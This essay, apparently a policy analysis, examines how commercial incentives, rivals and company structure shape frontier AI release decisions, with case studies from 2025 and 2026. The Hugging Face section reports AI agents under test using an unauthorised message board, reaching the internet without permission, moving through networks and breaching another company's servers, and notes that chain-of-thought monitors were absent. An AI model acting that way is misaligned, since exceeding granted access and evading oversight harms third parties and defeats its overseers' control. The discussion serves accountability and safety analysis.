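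Developers had to weigh safeguards against other uses of their time and money. Twenty-two of the 35 developers mentioned the engineering work involved, ten mentioned competing business priorities, and nine mentioned a lack of time. Twelve said that safeguards could make the agent less useful. Fifteen described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be someone else's job. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers often had more reasons to leave a risk than to fix it, unless they could tie it to business success.

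The developers still gave some weight to other people's interests. Fourteen worried about agents leaking confidential or personal information, and one ranked that risk highly because clients kept raising it. The finding about regulation is also encouraging, because it suggests that a law can turn a public harm into a business problem that a team will work on.

The study has limits as evidence about frontier releases. All the participants worked for one company, they built products on top of AI models, and nobody asked them whether to launch a frontier model. The researchers also relied on what developers said about their own work. But they recruited people who already had experience of reducing risks, so the participants probably cared more about risk than the average developer. If even these developers ranked risks largely by business success, commercial pressure probably has some effect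 at a frontier laboratory, where a launch is worth far more.

### What Anthropic told its investors

For years, outsiders had to guess at the finances of the frontier laboratories, until Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. American law requires this prospectus before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

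Anthropic's spending commitments give it a strong reason to keep releasing models that customers want. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion (about $2.7 billion a month), up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing with SpaceXAI alone. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which is more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of the year. Customers pay according to how much they use, while many of the infrastructure costs are fixed, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors slow growth could strain its finances.

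Anthropic could afford to delay a release by a few months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimated that the company had $131 billion on hand and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. It could also keep selling its existing models during the delay. Anthropic would be more likely to lose customers to a rival than to run out of money.

A recent launch seems to have helped OpenAI's business. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* says a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI declined to comment. It had also cut the prices of cheaper models, so the launch may not account for all of the faster growth.

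Shares give individuals a stake as well. Based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Dario Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and each of the other six founders had almost as much. A 10% fall in the price would cost each founder about $2 billion. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so personal spending gives them less of a motive than these sums suggest. But a founder who wants to fund good causes also has a reason to want a high share price.

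Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) predicted that the listing would create thousands of millionaires on paper, including administrative staff. That wealth could discourage employees from objecting to a launch. It could also free them to do so, because someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign. Shares that an employee has yet to earn, or that the company can take away, are a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

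CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic told investors that it must regularly judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might fail to recognise an ability it ought to restrict. It also said its models might advance too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

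Companies have a legal motive to list every conceivable risk, because investors can sue over one they omit. So the warnings are poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz even accuses the company of playing down the danger to look like a normal business. Still, after signing this document, Anthropic's leaders couldn't plausibly claim they had never considered such risks. But a critic who called a particular launch reckless would also have to show that the leaders knew of the risk from that model.

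Investors bought the shares anyway, paying $83 each when Anthropic had expected $70 to $78, and the price closed the first day at about $97. That price is very weak evidence about the danger of extinction, because no investor would survive to profit from predicting it. For smaller disasters, some shareholders ought to favour caution. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that funds tracking a stock-market index will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. These funds also own parts of banks, hospitals and software companies, so a cyberattack that cost the economy $1 trillion would reduce the value of their other holdings. But they will have little say over launches, because the founders control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

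### What holds developers back

A developer that causes a disaster may lose its reputation, and with it customers, staff and political support. But careful competitors could suffer too, so a careless developer wouldn't bear all the harm from its mistake. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier company could harm the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Events in 2026 also suggest that customers forgive quickly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and by October the company was telling investors that its growth had accelerated. Customers might react very differently to an incident that killed people.

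*Customers who need reliability* give developers a more regular incentive. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) describes Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so safe AI is also good business. The IBM interviews partly support him, because developers worked hardest on faults that would make a product unreliable. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' details, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen. It may prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

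Executives are also personally exposed to catastrophe, since they and their families would die with everyone else. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei gave a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", the top of the range he had given in 2023. He may believe that his company makes that outcome less likely, but his fear hasn't led him to stop developing AI.

Self-preservation is a weak restraint, as a rough calculation shows. American transport officials value preventing one death at a little over $13 million when they decide which safety measures are worth the money. On that scale, a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction costs an executive about $13,000 and humanity about $100 trillion. A very rich person would value their own life more highly, but even a figure a thousand times larger would be $13 million, far less than a $2 billion change in the value of a founder's shares.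 Many executives presumably care about other people too, and when the risk is to strangers, that concern has to provide nearly all the restraint.

The last restraint is *company structure*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects directors who choose to give up profit but does less to compel them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders, not the people a launch might harm, can sue to enforce the balance.

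The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, adds another check. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of the board, though they can't dismiss the chief executive directly. The board also has a committee on safety and risk. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks more suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The arrangement shields Anthropic from impatient outside investors but leaves much of the power with seven people who each own about $20 billion of shares.

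Anthropic warned investors that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some buyers might pay less for the shares because of the company's status. Given the high price, most buyers probably expected the purpose to cost them little, either because they thought safety would help sales or because they doubted Anthropic would sacrifice much for it. Mowshowitz notes that the company doesn't intend to slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does.

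The clearest test of such a structure came at OpenAI in November 2023. Its non-profit board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, who were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. Many employees had other reasons to support him, and the dispute wasn't about a particular launch, so it is unclear how much the money mattered. But the board couldn't enforce its decision, even with full legal power. Saunders, who worked there at the time, concluded that the company's governance had failed.

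### People without a stake

Saunders saw a related weakness in OpenAI's launch rules, which left the chief executive as the main judge of whether a model was safe enough. He said that until OpenAI backed away from its non-disparagement agreements, it could also have fired a member of its Safety Advisory Group who disagreed and used that person's shares to keep them quiet.

His advice to involve people without a conflict of interest covers more than financial conflicts. He argues that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. On this view, a company's own safety team can supply evidence and arguments, but it shouldn't be the only check on a launch.

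Anthropic's trustees come close to the kind of people he describes, since they have no money at stake, but they choose directors and don't approve individual launches. A more direct arrangement would let an outside reviewer, whose pay didn't depend on the decision, stop a launch. Suppose each of the five developers had such a reviewer, who also had a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the developer's, both would pass an unsafe model only 1% of the time, and the chance that any of the five released one would fall from 41% to about 5%. The reviewers would also hold back some safe models by mistake. They would need to run their own tests, because a reviewer who sees only the developer's evidence will tend to repeat the developer's errors.

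## Does it justify a release that a rival would make anyway?

An outside reviewer who blocks a release at one company has no power over the others. A developer can therefore admit that its model is dangerous and still argue that withholding it would do little good. If an equally dangerous model is on the market or soon will be, criminals can use that one instead. The developer would also lose customers, and with them some of its money for safety research and some of its influence over industry standards and new laws. A less careful company might then take the lead.

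In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) is hopeful about what such influence can achieve. He writes that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry as well as from its own models, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

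The argument justifies a particular release only if four things are true. A rival model must exist or be about to exist, and it must be as dangerous as the developer's own. The release must not make rivals go faster. Finally, the developer must have real influence that depends on the release and does enough good to outweigh any danger the release adds.

### How soon is "soon"?

Even if a rival will release an equally capable model later, releasing one now exposes the public to harm sooner. Suppose a new model would help criminals do $100 million of damage a month, and a rival will release its equal in six months. A developer that releases now causes up to $600 million of damage before the rival's launch. Software companies also lose six months in which they could have fixed the flaws that the model helps criminals exploit.

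Expectations about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Two developers may both prefer to wait, but release because each expects the other to release. Each prediction comes true, even though both developers would have waited if they had trusted each other.

The company in the lead has the weakest claim to this defence, because no rival has a model that matches its own. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. While that lead lasted, Anthropic could not have defended a wider release by pointing to a rival's equal model.

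### Dangerous compared with what?

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds compared with a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is chosen. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several possible baselines, including what people can do unaided, the models of an earlier year, the company's own last model and a competitor's model.

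Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without AI, 300 with the most dangerous model already on the market, and 310 once a new model is released. The new model adds 10 attacks a year, bringing the total added by AI to 210. A developer deciding on its own whether to withhold the model needs the first figure, while a government deciding whether AI has become too dangerous needs the second.

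*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. According to METR's comparison of the policies, OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under Meta's test, an equally capable rival model could keep Meta's below the threshold.

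When developers judge each release against the risk from models already on the market, ten releases that each add 10% can leave 2.6 times the original risk. A regulator with a fixed limit of twice the original risk would have blocked the eighth release. With the moving baseline, no release looks worse than the one before it, because every launch raises the level that developers use to judge the next. The real increase would be smaller if defenders improved faster than the models did, for example by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The workshop paper recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable.

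Marginal risk can also hide most of the danger when several companies act at once. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, complains that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. One reader replied with an example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and whoever builds it first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is then

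0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 89.3%.

With only two developers, the total risk would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.9 percentage points. The reader meant to show that one developer's marginal risk can be far smaller than an equal share of the total. But each of the three developers can make the same argument. Their marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, even though the entire 89% would disappear if all three stopped. According to another contribution to the discussion, the calculation leaves out possible coordination between the developers.

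### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Some developers have written the comparison with rivals into their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025 had policies that referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

| Company | What its policy allowed or considered in October 2025 |
|---|---|
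| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival had a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. |
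| Google DeepMind | It might lower its security level if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | It rated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including models with open weights. |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

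OpenAI's clause weakens the company's fixed baseline for biological weapons. The company judges how dangerous a model is by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, but it can consider today's competitors when deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses with the sensible argument that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same help from another. Williams and colleagues reply that before relying on this argument, a developer would have to establish that the rival's model had crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk.

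Developers can't easily establish any of them. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed a threshold, so it would struggle to assess a rival's. Anyone can test a model with open weights, such as DeepSeek's, but rivals keep many details of closed models and their safeguards secret. Developers also have a commercial reason to overestimate the danger of a competitor's product.

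Even if a rival would release an equally dangerous model, a second release may add to the total risk. A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find it hard to switch models. Someone may also combine two models with different strengths to do what neither could do alone. The harm from accidents depends on the number of users. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more patients. And if two models each carry an independent 1% risk of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

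Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline asking a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They note that biologists sometimes reason similarly when several laboratories already study the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

Competitor clauses can let the least careful company set the standard for everyone, much as the most optimistic one does in the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows the decline in safeguards but doesn't stop it. If the least careful company keeps cutting its safeguards, OpenAI can weaken its own too, as long as it stays more protective and judges each time that the overall risk hasn't meaningfully increased.

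The clauses may not protect developers in court either. A company that identifies a danger, adds safeguards and later weakens them can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare developers to the owners of five asbestos mines where the same person worked. Exposure at any two of the mines would have caused the worker's cancer, so each owner can say its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. The review concludes that nobody should accept comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public debate. It examines what the policies permit but not how often developers have used the clauses.

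### Speed and influence

There is some evidence that a release makes rivals work faster. Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Three years later, after Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5 on important tests, Altman declared one at OpenAI. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, he put several other projects aside, moved staff temporarily and held daily calls about improving ChatGPT. This shows that a strong release changes a rival's priorities, but not how much sooner the rival's next dangerous model arrives. Some of the effort went into ordinary product improvements.

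Amodei writes in his November essay that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A developer therefore has difficulty making both arguments for release, because it gains the most influence by having the best model but can claim that its release adds little danger only if others already have one just as good. Amodei replies that a company can still influence the industry from behind, though less powerfully.

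His best evidence came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. But the attack on Hugging Face had already put OpenAI under pressure, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls both promises excellent but says the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also argues that other companies follow Anthropic in racing towards superintelligence as well as in adopting its safety practices.

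If a release raises the total danger by 10%, the developer must use its influence to reduce the new total by about 9% to offset the increase. It can count only the influence it would lose by waiting. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and could still persuade its main rival to match a commitment in September, so it evidently kept its influence through a delay of that length. A developer that stopped releasing models for years might well lose its influence.

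### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic changed its own rules because of the argument about rivals. In September 2023, it published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. In October 2024, the company added the broader clause about competitors.

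Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer halt development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

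Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and those that stopped would find it harder to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that he understood the change but feared that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

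Anthropic's position is at least more candid than a promise it expected to break. Asking more of a leader than of a company that is catching up is also reasonable, because the leader's pause keeps a new danger off the market. But a promise to pause matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, and under the new policy Anthropic no longer has to pause when competition is close. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. If every developer adopted the same rule in a tight race, none would have to pause, however dangerous the models became.

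### Holding back together

An agreement among developers would remove the argument's main premise, that a rival would release its model anyway. In the LessWrong example, one developer quitting alone lowers the chance of disaster by 2.9 percentage points, while three quitting together eliminate it.

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company thought the leading laboratories would all have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he doubted that the call was genuine.

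On 28 July, AI workers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and addressed its central request to the US government. The software developer Simon Willison notes that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. The signatories included Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, "while building it too fast is reckless". He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be valuable. He proposed first putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies,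 and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

Competition law is a large part of that difficulty, since rivals that agree to restrict what they produce can look like a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that required every company to slow down would avoid the problem.

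Pachocki proposed a more specific limit on 22 November. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* explains, developers would agree not to pass certain thresholds until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ to the pieces that actually come next, then

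perplexity = exp(−average of ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He didn't propose that range, or any other figure, as the initial limit, and he gave no starting date. Laboratories can't compare their scores directly because they use different data. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing its score from the initial stage. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

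A shared standards body could help the companies agree on such things. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made in July. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

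Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up a safety body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. That list doesn't include a power to stop a release. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, and some people in the industry fear that the body could become a barrier to smaller competitors.

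Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the companies modeled the planned authority on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires most of them to join and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary body could still make rivals' safeguards easier to compare, which would make it harder to sustain false claims that those safeguards are weak, but it couldn't hold back a company that refused to join.

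### Must a developer that blames the race help to end it?

A developer that says it would stop if its rivals did is claiming that the race leaves it no choice. The Model Penal Code allows a similar defence for people who break the law to avoid a greater evil. However, someone who recklessly created the emergency, or was reckless in judging that they had no alternative, can't use that defence against a charge of recklessness. The excuse is also morally weak if the developer speeds up the race or opposes workable rules to slow it.

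A single company can't be obliged to succeed in ending the race, but it can reasonably be expected to say publicly what would make it stop, let outsiders check its claims, support laws that would bind it as well as its rivals, and respond when a competitor holds back. Those efforts would make the company more credible when it cites the race to justify a release, but they wouldn't make its next model safer.

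Mowshowitz suggests a useful test of sincerity, which is to ask Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country joined it. Someone who would still refuse isn't relying on the race argument. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build AI first, which a universal pause would prevent. But he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe, and those reasons would have to justify rejecting a universal pause without the race argument.

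Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the September essay, although Musk said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected industry-wide coordination. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused to slow down and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold China back. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Meta, signed a safety accord. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* notes that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it is not legally enforceable.

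In September, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave Anthropic a chance to hold back too. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic release no new top model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. He advised against announcing this because of the legal risk. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work, though smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei asked Congress for a longer waiting period and for a regulator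 that could ban dangerous releases. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. They didn't say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. In October, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month. The post concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also describes Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The November delay went further than that offer because it did not depend on rivals. Evaluators inside the company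 could confirm the delay for outsiders if Anthropic gave them the access it promised in September.

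## How do recent releases and withheld models fare under these tests?

Between April 2025 and September 2026, AI developers made six decisions that are useful test cases. We can judge each with the same four questions: what the developer knew; whom the model could harm, and how badly; which precautions the developer could have taken, and how burdensome they would have been; and who outside the company checked. In two cases the developer withheld a model, and one case concerns tests that OpenAI ran in private.

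### OpenAI's shorter safety tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models for dangers. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers now had days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless and said the company should be growing more cautious. Some researchers also said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and tests on near-final versions of models.

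Automated tools are a good answer only if they are fast enough. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. Suppose testers find a hidden ability at a steady rate and need 60 days on average. The chance that they find it within *t* days is

1 − e^(−t/60).

This gives a 95% chance for six months but only about 10% for six days. Tools that searched ten times as fast would raise the six-day chance to 63%, and matching the six-month chance would require searching 30 times as fast. Computers can easily do that with a fixed list of questions, but it is much harder when an expert has to work out which questions to ask.

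The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair to OpenAI, because six months was the whole testing period, while "less than a week" was what some testers got. The company's own staff may have started earlier, and they had learned from older models what to look for. But the danger was also greater by 2025. That February, OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. An engineered pandemic could kill people anywhere, whereas with a few more weeks of testing the company would have lost some sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor.

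Outside testers had no power to demand more time. City AM noted that neither Britain nor the United States had binding rules, only voluntary commitments to let safety institutes run limited tests.

If OpenAI saved a few weeks by dropping tests it knew were useful, the tester's word was fair, because the company had itself identified the danger. Anonymous accounts can't establish that it did. To judge that, we would need to know which tests OpenAI ran on a particular model, and whether more time would have settled any question still open at launch.

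### DeepSeek V3.2

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025. The model came close to the best American ones, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the model's system card did not mention any pre-release safety tests. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the piece, acknowledges that DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results, but he considers it "extremely irresponsible" if it ran none.

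Hashim also thinks V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. He knew of few concrete cases of serious harm involving DeepSeek's models, though people had reported some cyberattacks. This counts heavily against calling the release reckless, since recklessness requires a substantial risk. He worries about the habit of releasing open models without safety testing. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so testing before release is the developer's only chance to catch a dangerous ability. He gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

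Testing would have cost DeepSeek very little. Suppose a round of tests and a short delay cost $2 million and could prevent a $5 billion loss. The tests would be worth running if the chance of that loss was above 1 in 2,500. This assumes DeepSeek would have kept the weights private after a bad result, since the tests could prevent the loss only by changing the decision to release.

DeepSeek had also received an outside warning in September 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on several earlier DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of these models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. An American agency isn't a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, but DeepSeek could have repeated the test or published its own.

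On the available facts, DeepSeek was probably careless, though its model was probably harmless. Clifford would say that a developer that didn't check for dangers is just as guilty even if there were none to find. If evidence showed that DeepSeek had tested the model thoroughly in private, its fault would be not disclosing those tests, rather than carelessness.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic knew a lot about the danger of Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote in the system card that this "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave a limited set of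 partners access so they could find and repair flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the system card was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't selling.

Everyone who relies on ordinary software, including hospitals and banks, was a potential victim. Cutting off abusive customers after a public launch would not have been enough, because a criminal who had found a flaw would still know about it after losing the account.

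The restriction's benefit depends on how quickly software companies repair flaws and how long their head start lasts. If they repair half of the remaining flaws each month, a two-month head start would leave a quarter of the original flaws for attackers to find. The actual share would be higher because many organisations are slow to install repairs. The head start also lasts only until a rival catches up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model passed 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 68.6%.

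In June, Anthropic split its next generation of models into two products. *Behold Mythos!* describes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released first to selected partners because it had not designed the model to be "safe for general use". Anthropic warned that Fable's safeguards were imperfect.

By holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic lost sales and part of its lead, and security researchers outside the programme went without a tool that would have helped them. Anthropic alone decided which defenders got it first. Even so, Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, and the evidence supports him. This is the easiest of the six decisions to justify, because the company had found a specific danger to strangers and its precaution preserved much of the benefit to defenders.

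### The tests behind the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a review limited to launches would have missed the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe what staff learned and what they did about it.

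| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handled July's problems did not learn how significant this was. |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were using the board to move through the network. | On-call staff decided not to stop the test. |
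| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal system and caused an outage. | The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the system. The tests then resumed. |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the Hugging Face breach to the agents the next day. |

The main attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't know about it for a week. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

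The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into a customer's application at another company, Modal Labs, and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems. Nobody appears to have suffered physical harm. Forlini points out that a similar attack on a hospital or a bank could be much worse.

OpenAI already had a precaution that would probably have prevented the breach. Its monitoring software reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and raises an alarm. The company ran these monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The main drawback would have been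 needing roughly 20% more computing power.

The best defence of the missing safeguards is that a developer can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to hack. OpenAI runs such tests partly to learn which protections a product will need. That is a sound reason for switching off refusals, but not for going without a monitor, since monitoring doesn't change what the model can do. OpenAI also explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had prioritised the work it considered riskiest, namely internal use and major training runs. Setting priorities is reasonable, but it seems odd to leave out an experiment that asks a model to break into systems with its usual restraints removed.

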